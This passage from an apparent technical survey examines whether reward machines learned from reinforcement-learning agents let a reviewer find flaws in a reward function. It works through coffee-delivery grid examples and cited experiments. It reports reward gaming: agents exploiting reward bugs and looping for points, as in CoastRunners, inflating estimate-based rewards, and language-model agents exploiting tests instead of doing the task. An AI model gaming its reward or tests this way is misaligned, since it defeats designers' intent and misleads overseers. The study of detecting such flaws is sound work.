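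The four-state machine is much better for training, but the one-state machine is better for checking the reward because it contains only one fact, which is correct. A reviewer who reads the four states as stages of a task could conclude that a cookie counts only after the agent has pressed the button and inspected a room. The reward has no such rule. The agent has to press the button first because cookies don't exist until it does.

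Removing redundant states to make the machine easier to read is hard because the learner enters a reward of 0 for any combination of state and labels that it has never observed. For example, the agent can't eat a cookie in the state "no cookie", so the machine gives 0 for doing so, and this meaningless 0 makes the state look different from the others. A program that simplifies the machine must treat such entries as blanks.

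Another approach, used in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, is to infer one machine that tracks the environment and another that tracks the reward. In one of the paper's tests, the true environment machine had seven states and the true reward machine had three. A single machine doing both jobs could need up to 7 × 3 = 21 states, while someone reviewing the reward would need to check only the three in the reward machine. In the cookie domain, the cookie's location would belong in the environment machine.

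*Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, gives a larger example, an automaton learned for the first level of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to collect a key, which earns 100 points, and open a door, which earns another 300. The automaton has seven states, and most of its arrows are labelled with the names of ladders and a rope. The method includes these by design, because the agent gets a small bonus for reaching a new automaton state, which draws it towards the key. The automaton also includes a shortcut the agent found, a jump straight to the rope that skips the middle ladder. It is a useful map of how to reach the key, but as a description of the reward it contains several steps that earn no points in the game.

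A preference for simple machines can also remove something the reward does contain. Parac and colleagues let their learner leave a trace unexplained for a penalty, and they construct a case where this goes wrong even without sensor noise. The task is to visit either A or B. Each arrow in the machine adds a penalty of 6, and the penalties for unexplained traces add up to 10. After one visit to each place, ignoring the visit to B adds a penalty of 5, which is less than the penalty for another arrow, so the machine rewards A alone. After another visit to B, the penalties shift and the learner switches to a machine that rewards B alone. It can alternate forever, though each switch eventually takes exponentially more episodes. Parac and colleagues consider the endless cycle unlikely in practice. Still, a reviewer who saw either machine would think that the reward had left out one of the two places.

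### Averages that hide a rare payment

Because the learner of Toro Icarte and colleagues chooses its states by how well they predict the next labels, it has to fill in the rewards afterwards. It uses an average:

reward shown for (u, σ) = (sum of the rewards received for σ in state u) / (number of times this happened + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose Ada's code has a new bug. Entering the office without coffee should earn 0, but the code gives 1 if the agent has visited the mail exactly three times. While the agent explores at random, this happens on 1 of every 50 visits to the office without coffee. The other 49 earn 0, so the machine shows a reward of 1/50 = 0.02, which rounds to 0.0 at one decimal place.

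Ada could easily take 0.02 for noise. But a trained agent can trigger the bug on purpose, rather than by chance, by visiting the mail three times. It then collects the full reward of 1, fifty times what the machine shows. The agent can also keep training on the real rewards and use the machine only as memory, in which case the average doesn't stop it from finding the bug.

A learner that must fit every reward exactly, like that of Xu and colleagues, would add states to separate the two cases, so its machine would be larger and contain the bug.

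If the reward were truly random, averaging it would not harm training. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* proves that machines with the same expected rewards lead to the same optimal policy. A 2 per cent chance of a reward of 1, whatever the agent has done before, has the same expected reward as a certain 0.02. Ada can't tell from the 0.02 alone which of the two she has. If the program also printed the smallest and largest reward behind each average, she would see a range from 0 to 1 and know to investigate.

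### Parts of the machine that no episode reaches

A task automaton needs a next state for every combination of state and label, including those that never occur. Ada's four-state machine has 4 × 4 = 16 entries, counting "no label" as a label. If four of these combinations never occur, their next states can be filled in 4⁴ = 256 ways, all of which fit the data. Abate and colleagues prove that even an agent that could see the automaton's current state might learn only the part that attainable traces cover.

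Training can shrink the covered part. Parac and colleagues warn that once an agent starts to exploit a machine, its episodes concentrate on near-optimal paths. It may collect only successes along a single route, which leaves the learner with no examples of failures or other routes. Suppose Ada's agent has learned from her corrected code to avoid plants. If the learner uses only recent episodes, none of them will show a broken plant followed by an unrewarded delivery. The simplest machine that fits has two arrows, one for coffee and one for the office, the same as the machine learned from her original faulty code. Ada would think her correction had failed, but the evidence for it is missing because the agent learned to avoid plants.

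Learners that must fit every stored trace are less vulnerable, because the early random episodes probably include a few broken plants. The learner of Parac and colleagues can ignore rare traces, so it adds examples generated from the previous machine, namely the paths from the start to success or failure and shorter versions of those paths. This preserves rules that the agent no longer tests. But the previous machine also determines which of the generated examples count as successes, so the examples support keeping any false step it contains.

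Even more machines fit when a learner sees only behaviour. Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent if their optimal policies produce the same behaviour after every attainable sequence of labels. Their 2025 method can recover the true machine only up to this equivalence. Machines that assign the same rewards to all attainable traces are always policy-equivalent, but policy-equivalent machines may assign different rewards. Their 2026 paper calls the problem ill-posed for this reason.

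In one of their examples, a robot has to stack blocks in arrangement *a* and then *b* without passing through a prohibited arrangement *d*. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through *d*, it earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases its later actions don't affect the reward, and the mathematical model has it act at random, so someone who watches it afterwards cannot tell whether it succeeded. With a limit of four states, the size of the true machine, the method found more than 1,000 machines consistent with the robot's behaviour.

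### Changing the building

The most direct remedy is to make the labels occur separately. If Ada opens a second door to the office in her simulator, away from both the mail and the coffee machine, two short episodes are enough to show which steps the reward depends on. An agent that walks in without coffee earns 0, so coffee is required. An agent that brings coffee through the new door without touching the mail still earns 1, which shows that the mail step is unnecessary.

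To choose which wall to open, Ada can run the product search on two candidate machines and change the floor plan so that the trace it returns, such as (coffee, office), becomes attainable. If her code accepts labels directly, she can feed it the trace without changing the floor plan.

Randomised floor plans can help rule out some false steps without a specific question to test. Parac and colleagues ran each of their Office World experiments on five sets of ten randomly generated maps, with the agent and objects placed at random. If the mail blocks the door on one map and lies in a corner on another, combining episodes from both gives a learner evidence that the mail is unnecessary. Random maps don't help with links that hold on every map, such as a locked drawer that never opens without a key. Ada also may not be able to change a real building or another company's simulator.

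### Adding examples of what cannot happen

Parac and colleagues suggest a different way to recover the missing coffee step. The learner would generate negative examples, traces that its current automaton accepts but the environment cannot produce, and then look for an automaton that rejects them. In the building where the coffee machine blocks the door, (office) is such a trace. The smallest automaton that accepts (coffee, office) and rejects (office) needs a state for having coffee, so it includes the missing step.

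This makes the machine match Ada's reward, but the machine would require coffee even if her reward did not. If she had forgotten coffee and written code that gives 1 for reaching the office, the episodes and the negative example would be the same, so the learned machine would be the same too. The remedy would then hide the missing constraint until somebody opened a second door and the agent began arriving without coffee. Negative examples add facts about the building to the machine, which helps an agent that uses the machine to plan but makes the machine a less reliable description of the reward.

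Hasanbeig and colleagues already use a version of this method. Their learner receives only traces that occurred, and a one-state automaton that accepts everything would fit all of them. To avoid this, the program blocks any sequence of *l* labels that the candidate automaton allows but the recorded traces do not contain. They set *l* to 2 by default.

Choosing *l* is difficult. Suppose the coffee, the mail and the office lie along one corridor in that order, and the program leaves out steps with no label. The label just before the office is then always "mail", so no window of two labels contains both coffee and office. A window of three does, but it also rules out (plant, mail, office) if the agent never broke a plant just before reaching the mail, even though the building allows it. Parac and colleagues call the choice task-dependent and suggest that a general solution may need an explicit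 model of how the labels cause one another.

### Showing the reviewer more than one machine

The learner could also show Ada when more than one machine fits the data. Shehab and colleagues list all the machines that fit by adding a constraint after each solution to stop the program from returning it again. On a task in which a robot patrols four rooms in order, they found six solutions, but these were all the same machine with its states renamed. The start state is fixed, and the other three can be named in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The learner would have to remove such duplicates before showing Ada the list.

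Ada could more easily ask about individual traces, since a list of 1,000 different machines would not help a reviewer. For any trace, a solver can search for two machines that both fit the data but assign the trace different rewards. If it finds such a pair, the data don't determine the reward for that trace, and she has to test it some other way. In the building with the mail in front of the door, the data leave the reward for (coffee, office) open but determine the reward for (coffee, plant, mail, office) if the agent has produced that trace at least once. If every machine that fits gives the wrong reward for an attainable trace, Ada has good reason to suspect her code.

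This reasoning depends on the maximum number of states a machine may have. The bug that rewards an agent after three visits to the mail requires additional states to count the visits. If the agent never triggered the bug during training and the limit is too low for a machine that contains it, every machine the solver finds may give the normal reward. In the block-stacking example of Shehab and colleagues, the solver found more than 1,000 machines with a limit of four states, but only one, apart from renaming, with a limit of three. That machine was not the true one, which has four states.

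## Which reward flaws can be seen in constructed examples

Suppose the learned machine reproduces Ada's implemented reward exactly on every attainable trace. Whether she can find a flaw by reading the machine depends on the kind of flaw, because some add an arrow or change a number and others don't show up in it. The examples here assume a patient reader who knows what the task should be, and real reviewers may be less patient or less sure of the task.

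### A forgotten penalty

Ada can find the missing plant rule by reading down the plant column in a full table of the three-state machine, but in a drawing that leaves out loops, she has to notice that an arrow is missing. A program could print every label that never changes the state or the reward, but she would still have to pick out the plant from the other unused labels.

If nobody built a plant detector, an agent that crushes a plant on its way from the coffee to the office produces the same trace (coffee, nothing, office) as an agent that steps on bare floor. No machine that reads only "coffee" and "office" can treat the two differently, so this flaw leaves no gap in the table or the drawing. Comparing the machine with a hand-written one doesn't help either, because Ada can't write a rule about plants without a label for them. She has to check the list of labels, preferably against a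 list she wrote beforehand of things she cares about, or watch the trained agent.

Missing records cause similar trouble in tests of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other tools. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of detecting runs in which an agent got its score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. A detector that read only the run's transcript was 36 per cent accurate, while their own system, which used events recorded by the test infrastructure, was 96 per cent accurate. The two detectors differ in other ways too, so the missing events may not explain the whole gap.

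### Loops that pay

The best-known rewarded loop comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress around it. A trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

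Nobody learned an automaton from this agent's rewards, but one is easy to draw. If only targets earn points, the automaton needs a single state, with an arrow labelled "target" that leads back to the same state and gives a reward each time. Anyone who expected a race would see that the automaton gives no reward for getting round the course.

A rewarded loop is not always a flaw. The cookie task rewards every cookie, and its designers wanted the agent to keep going. To tell whether a loop is a flaw, the reader has to know whether the designer wants repetition and, if not, whether repeating earns more reward than finishing.

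Suppose Ada adds a reward of 0.1 for picking up coffee, as encouragement, and her code pays it every time the agent steps onto the coffee cell. The office is three steps from the coffee. Counting from the first pick-up, an agent that delivers straight away gets 0.1 + γ³. An agent that keeps stepping off the coffee cell and back on gets

0.1 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − γ²).

With γ = 0.9, delivering is worth 0.83 and looping 0.53, so the agent delivers the coffee. With γ = 0.99, delivering is worth 1.07 and looping 5.03, so in a long episode the agent steps on and off the coffee cell until time has almost run out. The learned machine is the same in both cases because it doesn't include the discount factor. Ada can see the loop, but she needs γ and the distances to know whether the agent will use it.

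Some shortcuts in learning can also hide a loop. Parac and colleagues, following earlier work, compress each trace by deleting the steps with no label and then merging neighbouring repeats. The trace (coffee, nothing, coffee, nothing, coffee) becomes (coffee), so three rewarded events look like one. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, speed up their search by forbidding the machine to return to a state it has left. The machine can still have a transition from a state to itself, but a circuit through several states becomes a chain, with new states for every lap. If a robot earned a reward for each lap of four rooms, its machine would look like a long sequence of separate tasks.

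### An order the reward does not require

Suppose Ada wants the agent to collect the mail first and the coffee second, so that the coffee is still hot when it reaches the office. Her intended machine is a single path through four states: start, has mail, has both, done. Coffee that the agent picks up before the mail doesn't count. But her code checks only that the agent has both items at the office. The machine for that reward has a fifth state, "has coffee", and a second path through it.

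This flaw is easier to see than a forgotten plant because it adds one state and two arrows to the drawing of the automaton. Ada only has to decide whether she wants the path where the agent takes the coffee first.

But the extra path appears only if the learner has evidence for it. Hyde and Santos tested their method on an Office World task that accepts coffee and mail in either order. Tracking both orders takes four states, not counting the end of the task, but the learned machines averaged about 3.2 over ten trials. Hyde and Santos explain that the agent sometimes settled on one order, so the machine needed fewer states. If that order were mail first, Ada would see the machine she wanted, although her code would still accept cold coffee. The flaw does no harm while the agent keeps to that order, but it could matter if somebody moved the mail.

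### Rewards of the wrong size

Suppose Ada remembers the plants but subtracts 0.1 for stepping on one instead of withholding the delivery reward. On her floor plan, the 6-step route over a plant was worth 0.59 and the 10-step clean route 0.39. If the agent steps on the plant at its third step, the penalty lowers the value of that route by 0.1 × 0.9² ≈ 0.08, to 0.51, so the agent still tramples the plant. The penalty would have to be more than about 0.25 for the agent to take the clean route. With γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the value of the longer route much less, and a penalty of about 0.04 would be enough.

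The learned machine has −0.1 in every entry where a plant matters. A reader who checks only that plants carry a penalty will approve the machine. To judge whether the penalty is the right size, Ada needs the route lengths and the discount factor, neither of which is in the machine, or a program that uses them to compute the best policy.

In some tasks, a careful reader can find a reward flaw by adding up the numbers on the automaton's arrows. Hyde and Santos built a test environment called Breakfastworld, in which cooking gives a reward of -0.1 and cooking for a second turn gives another -0.3. Eating then gives 1 if the agent has cooked once and 2 if it has cooked twice. Ignoring discounting, the totals are 0.9 and 1.6, so the agent should make a well-cooked breakfast. (The agent receives the total again when it leaves the house, which doesn't change the ranking.) If somebody had typed -1.3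 instead of -0.3, the totals would be 0.9 and 0.6, and the best policy would be to eat the food undercooked.

Many automaton learners don't record the sizes of rewards. *FORM* assumes a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and omits rewards from its diagrams. Parac and colleagues fix the rewards at 1 for success, −1 for a dead end and 0 for anything unfinished, so that they can concentrate on the structure of the machine. Neither kind of machine can represent a penalty of 0.1, so a reviewer couldn't use either to check one.

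### Detectors that fire wrongly

Suppose the coffee detector also fires at a tea machine, which is closer to the office. Ada's reward code uses the same detector, so an agent that brings tea to the office earns 1. The trace is (coffee, office), and the learned machine rewards coffee followed by the office, exactly as it would with a perfect detector. The learned machine correctly describes how reward depends on the labels, but the label "coffee" is wrong at the tea machine. Ada could find this fault by checking where the detector fires, but not by reading the learned machine.

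Even a good detector can be wrong surprisingly often when it fires. Parac and colleagues work through an example in which coffee is present in 2 of the 108 cells. The sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, both where there is coffee and where there is none. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, the probability that there is coffee when the sensor fires is

(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

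Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, studied what agents do when their labels are unreliable but the reward is correct. In their simplest task, a robot on a small grid has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The four squares on the right contain gold. The hand-written reward machine moves to a new state when the robot digs up gold, and gives a reward of 1 when the robot then reaches the depot. Reaching the depot without gold ends the episode with no such reward, and every move has a penalty of 0.05. The robot is not told during an episode whether it has found gold. It has only an estimate of whether each square contains gold, and some of these estimates are wrong.

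Li, Chen and colleagues tested a method that keeps a running probability that the robot has gold and treats each dig as independent evidence. Their 2024 paper, *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, gives the example of a square with an estimated 0.3 probability of containing gold. After *k* digs there, the running probability is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, or 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two and 0.97 after ten. But the square either contains gold or it doesn't, so the probability should stay at 0.3. In the 2022 experiments, agents that used this method usually dug in the same square repeatedly. A variant that counted only the first dig in each square handled the wrong estimates much better.

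The extra digging earned nothing, because the reward depended on real gold. The agents were exploiting an error in their own memory, which is not gaming as defined here. It would be gaming if the reward code also used the running probability. If the code rewarded any robot that arrived with a probability above 0.9, seven digs in a worthless square with an estimate of 0.3 would earn the full reward. Either way, a reviewer would see a machine that requires gold and then the depot, and would have no reason to object.

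The 2024 paper reports similar behaviour in larger tasks:

- In a driving task, the car has only a forward-facing camera and gets a delayed penalty for running a red light. Agents that used the most likely label at each step often reversed through the junction, where they couldn't see the light.
- In a cleaning task, the robot doesn't know which chores need doing until it enters the kitchen. Agents that treated each step as independent evidence often stayed in the foyer while their estimate that the chores were done rose towards certainty. In the 2022 version, each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done at the start, so after ten steps outside the kitchen the estimate for each one is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98.

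Li and colleagues propose training a network to estimate the machine's state from the whole history, so that it can learn which errors occur together. Agents with this network did about as well as agents that had the true labels. However, the network needs examples labelled with the correct machine states, and they warn that there may be too few examples of rare transitions. Anyone who has such examples could also use them to test the detector directly.

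### When identical traces earn different rewards

Learning itself can expose a problem in one case, when the same sequence of labels earns different rewards. Suppose Ada's receptionist, who can tell tea from coffee, now decides whether the agent gets its reward, while the detector still fires at both machines. The trace (coffee, office) then earns 1 in some episodes and 0 in others. A deterministic reward machine always outputs the same rewards for the same sequence of labels, so no such machine can fit both kinds of episode, however many states it has. Unless the reward is random, the labels must be wrong or leave out something that the reward depends on.

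*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example set in an office grid with two rows and five columns. The agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without meeting an obstacle. Sensor errors make the detected labels differ from the true ones.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
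| Top, true | nothing | coffee | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Bottom, true | nothing | obstacle | obstacle | office | nothing |
| Top, detected | nothing | coffee + obstacle | nothing | office | nothing |
| Bottom, detected | nothing | coffee | office + obstacle | office | nothing |

The agent starts at the top left, walks along the top row to column 4, and steps down into the office. The true trace is (nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office), with a reward of 1 at the end. The detected trace is (nothing, coffee + obstacle, nothing, office, office), with the same rewards. The correct machine doesn't fit the detected trace, because the false obstacle in column 2 sends it to its failed state.

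This mismatch doesn't yet rule out other machines. Verginis and colleagues conclude that none exists, because the detected labels are ambiguous. Whether that is right depends on how the agent can move. Suppose it can stay in a cell for one step, for instance by walking into a wall. It could then wait in column 4 of the top row instead of stepping down:

| Last step | Detected trace | Final reward |
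|---|---|---|
| Down into the real office | nothing, coffee + obstacle, nothing, office, office | 1 |
| Wait in the misread cell | nothing, coffee + obstacle, nothing, office, office | 0 |

The traces are identical and the rewards differ, so no deterministic machine fits.

But if the agent always starts at the top left and has to change cells at every step, a machine does exist. The agent alternates between cells like the black and white squares of a chessboard, so it can enter the misread cell only on an odd-numbered move and the real office only on an even-numbered one. A machine can separate the two by splitting its "has coffee" state into one for odd moves and one for even moves. The other detected labels are wrong, but each belongs to a single cell, so the machine can treat "coffee + obstacle" as coffee and both "coffee" and "office + obstacle" as obstacles. This machine reproduces every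 reward exactly. Under its rules, coffee counts only if the agent detects an obstacle in the same place, and the office counts only after an even number of moves.

### Why a growing machine is a weaker sign

Bad labels give the odd-and-even machine only one more state than the correct machine, but they could add many more in larger environments. A reviewer might therefore suspect bad labels when a machine keeps growing, though it may also grow because the task has many stages, the learner is tracking the environment, or the agent has triggered part of the reward for the first time.

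Growth in the number of states also can't prove that the labels are wrong. Any finite set of traces without a direct conflict fits some machine, although it may have to be a very large tree with a branch for each trace. If the traces do conflict, adding states will never produce a machine that fits them. Verginis and colleagues warn that wrong labels can lead the search to produce arbitrarily large machines, so they suggest limiting the number of states and returning to the last valid machine if the search fails. With a limit of ten, however, a failed search could mean either that the traces conflict or that the task needs more than ten states.

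Looking for conflicts directly is better. A program can store all the traces in a tree and check whether any branch has two different rewards at the same point. This takes a single pass through the data and, if there is a conflict, returns two episodes that Ada can replay and compare. In the office example from Verginis and colleagues, she would find that the agent was in different cells when the detector reported "office".

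There was no alarm when Ada's code read the same faulty detector as the learner, because tea and coffee then always earned the same reward. The alarm also fails to reveal a forgotten penalty. Without a plant detector, the trace (coffee, nothing, office) sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0 if Ada's code correctly withholds the reward after a broken plant. This raises the alarm even though her reward is right. With her original code, which ignores plants, the trace always earns 1 and there is no alarm. Conflicts can therefore expose a condition that the reward contains and the labels lack, but not one that is missing from the reward.

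Learners that average rewards or ignore unlikely traces hide conflicts that could indicate a flawed reward. A program meant for reviewers should therefore list the conflicts it averaged out or ignored.

### Learning the labels too

Some methods learn the relevant events from raw data instead of using a fixed list of labels. Hyde and Santos define a reward conflict as two occurrences of the same step (the same state, action and next state) with different rewards. In the coffee task, the step into the office sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes 0. Their program starts with two machine states and searches for "hidden triggers", steps that move the machine from one state to another, so that every conflict disappears. It chooses the solution with the fewest triggers and adds a machine state if there is no solution.

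The method worked without labels on four Office World tasks, and the agent eventually performed optimally in all of them. The total solving time was about 0.1 seconds for delivering coffee and 12,000 seconds (more than three hours) for visiting four rooms in order.

Such a method could reveal a rule about an event that nobody had labelled. If Ada's code withheld the reward after the agent broke a plant, the learned machine could include a trigger such as "moves left from column 5 to column 4 in row 6". She would need the floor plan to know that there is a plant in that cell. An agent can enter an open cell from four sides, so one plant could appear as four separate triggers. The method also requires discrete states. Even if a version worked with camera images, Ada would have to compare pairs of pictures and guess which difference mattered.

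If the reward mistakenly ignores plants, stepping on one never causes a reward conflict, so the program would not create a trigger for it and the mistake would still be hidden.

A method that learns from behaviour can find a prohibition without being given a label for it, as long as the behaviour complies with the prohibition. Shehab and colleagues (2026) infer both the labels and the machine's transitions from an expert's choices, and leave the reward values to other methods. In one test, a robot in a 4-by-4-cell warehouse carries goods from a pick-up point to a drop-off point and avoids a danger zone of four cells. Given the expert's choices after histories of up to nine steps, the program put the four dangerous cells in a separate group. It found 12 solutions, which differed only in the names of states and labels. With histories of up to three steps, more than 150,000 candidates fitted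 the expert's choices.

The group of four dangerous cells has no name, so a reviewer would have to work out what the cells have in common. If the expert had trained on Ada's original code, the program would not need to distinguish plants from bare floor.

### Language-model agents

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a reward machine inferred from the rewards of a language-model agent. In the closest work, *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) instead used agents' actions to build finite-state machines. They drew on twelve public collections of agent runs, including coding, web browsing and customer service. The machines had between 7 and 43 states, and features based on them helped predict which runs would fail.

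The machines that Cho and colleagues learn would be of little use for checking a reward, even with rewards added to their arrows. Their method merges all the points in the runs that follow the same type of action, so each state records only the most recent action. In the coffee task, such a machine would no longer have a record of the coffee once the agent read another label.

Other recent work starts from a known automaton or uses a model to generate one. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) hides a known automaton and tests whether training on sparse rewards leads an agent to track the automaton's state. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) to generate reward machines, much as *RM-VLM* does from task descriptions. A machine generated this way describes a requested task, so it could serve as the intended machine in a comparison, but it isn't evidence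 of which behavior an existing reward function rewards.

The evidence on which flaws are visible therefore comes mainly from grid worlds and small constructed tasks:

| Flaw | Trace in the learned machine | What the reviewer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten penalty for an event with a label | The label never changes the state or reward; a drawing without loops has no arrow for it | That the event matters |
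| Forgotten penalty for an event without a label | None | That the event matters and has no label |
| Loop that pays repeatedly | A rewarded cycle, unless the learner compresses or unrolls it | Whether repetition is wanted, the discount factor and the distances |
| Required order left out | An extra path, if the learner has evidence of it | Which order the task requires |
| Reward of the wrong size | A wrong number on an arrow, if the learner records sizes | The discount factor and the lengths of the routes |
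| Faulty detector that also feeds the reward | None; the machine looks correct | Where the detector fires |
| Faulty detector, with a reward from another source | No machine fits if identical traces earn different rewards; otherwise there may be extra states | Whether the reward is random, and what happened in the conflicting episodes |

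## Simulation experiments comparing learned and hand-written automata

The constructed examples start from the assumption that the learner has found a machine that matches the reward. Researchers use simulations to test how well learners do this, often by comparing a learned machine with one they wrote themselves. The hand-written machine is correct by design, because the same researchers decide what the simulator rewards. The experiments therefore show how well a learner reproduces a known reward, but give much less evidence about whether anyone could find a mistake in that reward.

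The October 2026 paper by Parac and colleagues has the most detailed of these comparisons. They trained four kinds of agent:

- one with a machine learned by their own method, which allows for sensor errors
- one with a machine learned by the older method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, which trusts every sensor reading
- one with a hand-written machine, which they call "Perfect RM" and treat as an upper limit
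- one with no machine, only a neural network with a memory of its own.

Three of the six tasks take place in Office World. The other three use WaterWorld, where the agent is a ball that floats among twelve moving balls, two of each of six colours, and has to touch those of certain colours. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the agent can't treat WaterWorld as a grid.

Parac and colleagues set the noise level by "sensor confidence", the probability that a reported event is really there, and tested values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first events in the task were noisy. The score was the undiscounted total reward per episode, averaged over the random maps in Office World and over five random starting arrangements in WaterWorld.

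| Task | Learned machine compared with the hand-written one | Older learner that trusts its sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Same return, slower to converge | Good with perfect sensors, much worse with noise |
| Coffee and mail in any order, then office | Similar return | Good with perfect sensors, even worse with noise than on the coffee task |
| Places A, B, C and D in order | Reaches the goal at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | Good with perfect sensors, fails with noise |
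| Red, green and blue in order | Nearly as fast to converge | Good with perfect sensors, much worse with noise |
| Red before green, blue at any time | Same return and speed | Worse with noise |
| Red, green, blue and cyan in order | Solves the task at every noise level | Fails even with perfect sensors |

The agent without a machine failed on all the Office World tasks and on the four-colour task. The older learner failed on the four-colour task because the program added all the conflicting traces from a training round at once, and the search for a machine that fitted them ran out of time. The same method had solved this task in its original paper.

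Learned machines did worse as tasks got longer. At a confidence of 0.8, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places in order, slightly worse with four and much worse with five. The learner turns each noisy episode into ten sampled traces, each of which keeps a correctly detected event with a probability of 0.8. The probability that a trace keeps all the required events is therefore 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 for three places, 0.41 for four and 0.33 for five, before counting false detections. The search also took up more of the training time, rising from less than 0.01 per cent on the coffee task to an average of 27 per cent for four places at a confidence of 0.8, and 75 per cent in the worst run.

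In another test, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes of the coffee task. They rated each classifier by its F1 score, which combines missed events and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the decorations, which are the only thing the task requires the agent to avoid. Neither agent reached the best possible return, and the one with the learned machine did slightly worse than the one with the hand-written machine.

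### When the learned machine beat the hand-written one

Parac and colleagues also ran the coffee task with noise in the coffee, office and decoration sensors at the same time. To their surprise, the agent with the learned machine received more reward than the agent with the hand-written one.

The explanation starts with the running probabilities that an agent keeps for the machine's states when it can't trust its labels, as in the gold-digging task. Its basic reward in training comes from these probabilities:

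reward = (increase in the probability of "done") − (increase in the probability of "failed").

The program ends the episode once the probabilities of "done" and "failed" add up to at least 0.5.

Suppose every sensor has a confidence of 0.8 and the agent is far from both the coffee and the office. The coffee sensor fires by mistake, and the probability of "has coffee" rises from about 0 to 0.8. Later the office sensor also fires by mistake, so the probability of "done" rises to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The agent gets a training reward of 0.64 without delivering any coffee, and the episode ends before it can make a real delivery.

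Such mistakes are common enough to matter because an episode can last 500 steps. If 2 of the 108 cells have coffee, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a coffee sensor that fires by mistake about once in 213 steps. With a single office, the office sensor does so about once in 429 steps.

According to Parac and colleagues, the learned machine moves probability towards "done" more slowly, so fewer episodes end in a false success, which makes the policy easier to learn. A false decoration reading can also end an episode, because it moves a probability of 0.8 to "failed" in the hand-written machine, but their explanation covers only false successes.

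A machine can have this advantage and still describe the reward wrongly. Suppose a machine requires two coffee readings before the office counts. One false coffee reading and one false office reading would leave its probability of "done" near 0, so the episode would continue. The agent could satisfy the extra rule by stepping off the coffee cell and back on, and the extra steps wouldn't lower an undiscounted score. Under heavy noise, this machine might well earn more than the correct one, but a reviewer who read it would find a two-coffee rule that the reward doesn't have.

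Two correct machines can also affect training differently. Parac and colleagues give their agents a bonus for moving closer to "done" in the machine's diagram. A state's value is the number of states minus the number of arrows on the shortest path to "done", and a move earns γ × (new value) − (old value). Their hand-written coffee machine has four states and an arrow from "start" to "done" for a cell that contains both coffee and the office. "Start" and "has coffee" are therefore each one arrow from "done", so both have the value 4 − 1 = 3. With γ = 0.99, picking up coffee earns a bonus of 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03.

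Without the direct arrow, "start" has a value of 2, and picking up coffee earns a bonus of 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. If coffee and the office never share a cell, the machines with and without the arrow assign the same task reward to every attainable trace, but only the one without it gives a bonus for picking up coffee. The bonus doesn't change which policy is best, though it can change how soon the agent finds that policy.

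A higher return is therefore weak evidence that a machine describes the task correctly. The learned machine in the noisy experiment may agree with the hand-written one on every attainable trace, or it may contain a false rule that happens to increase the return.

Equal returns can be just as misleading. Suppose Ada's code ignores plants, and she trains one agent with the three-state machine and another with the four-state machine she intended. The first agent tramples a plant and delivers the coffee, while the second takes the detour and delivers it too. Both earn an undiscounted return of 1 under her code, so comparing returns would not reveal that only one machine has the plant rule.

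The training reward comes from the agent's own estimates, so it also allows the kind of gaming that was only hypothetical in the gold-digging task. An agent with coffee could raise its reward by waiting in a cell that the office sensor misreads. Parac and colleagues report that such overestimation had little effect in their experiments.

### Machines too short to describe the task

The experiments show that a learner can make a machine too short, although short machines are easier to read. Parac and colleagues' learner balances the machine's length against penalties for unexplained traces, as in the task with places A and B. Here each arrow adds 2 to the length, and each condition on it adds 1. The "penalty budget" is the total penalty if the machine explains none of the traces.

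On the coffee-and-mail task, budgets of 100 and 200 produced machines too compact to solve the task reliably. Larger budgets gave better results, though with more variation. Parac and colleagues chose 3,200, the smallest budget at which the search consistently found a solution within an hour.

The budget can determine whether the learner includes a rule. Suppose that the traces that show the need for a rule carry 2 per cent of the total penalty, and that the rule takes one arrow with one condition, which adds 3 to the score the learner minimises. With a budget of 100, ignoring those traces adds only 2, so the learner leaves the rule out. With a budget of 3,200, ignoring them adds 64, so the learner keeps the rule. A reviewer who sees only the machine can't tell whether a missing rule was absent from the reward or was left out because the budget was too small.

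The timing of the review also matters. An agent that moves at random is more likely to step on a decoration than to complete the coffee task. Without a correction for this imbalance, the first machines that Parac and colleagues learned contained only the rule about avoiding decorations and had no path to success. As the agent learned to avoid decorations, it produced more useful traces, and the machines improved. Giving successes, failures and unfinished episodes equal weight made learning faster and more stable.

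Such an early machine would reassure Ada about her plants and alarm her about her coffee, even if her code handled both correctly. The learner found the decoration rule so easily partly because stepping on a decoration ends the episode in these experiments, unlike in Ada's office.

### What other experiments measure

Abate and colleagues use a stricter test than return. They check whether their program recovers the right transitions between states, and how long it takes. They ran it on grids of 3 by 3, 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 cells with three hand-written automata:

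- three states: get coffee, then go upstairs
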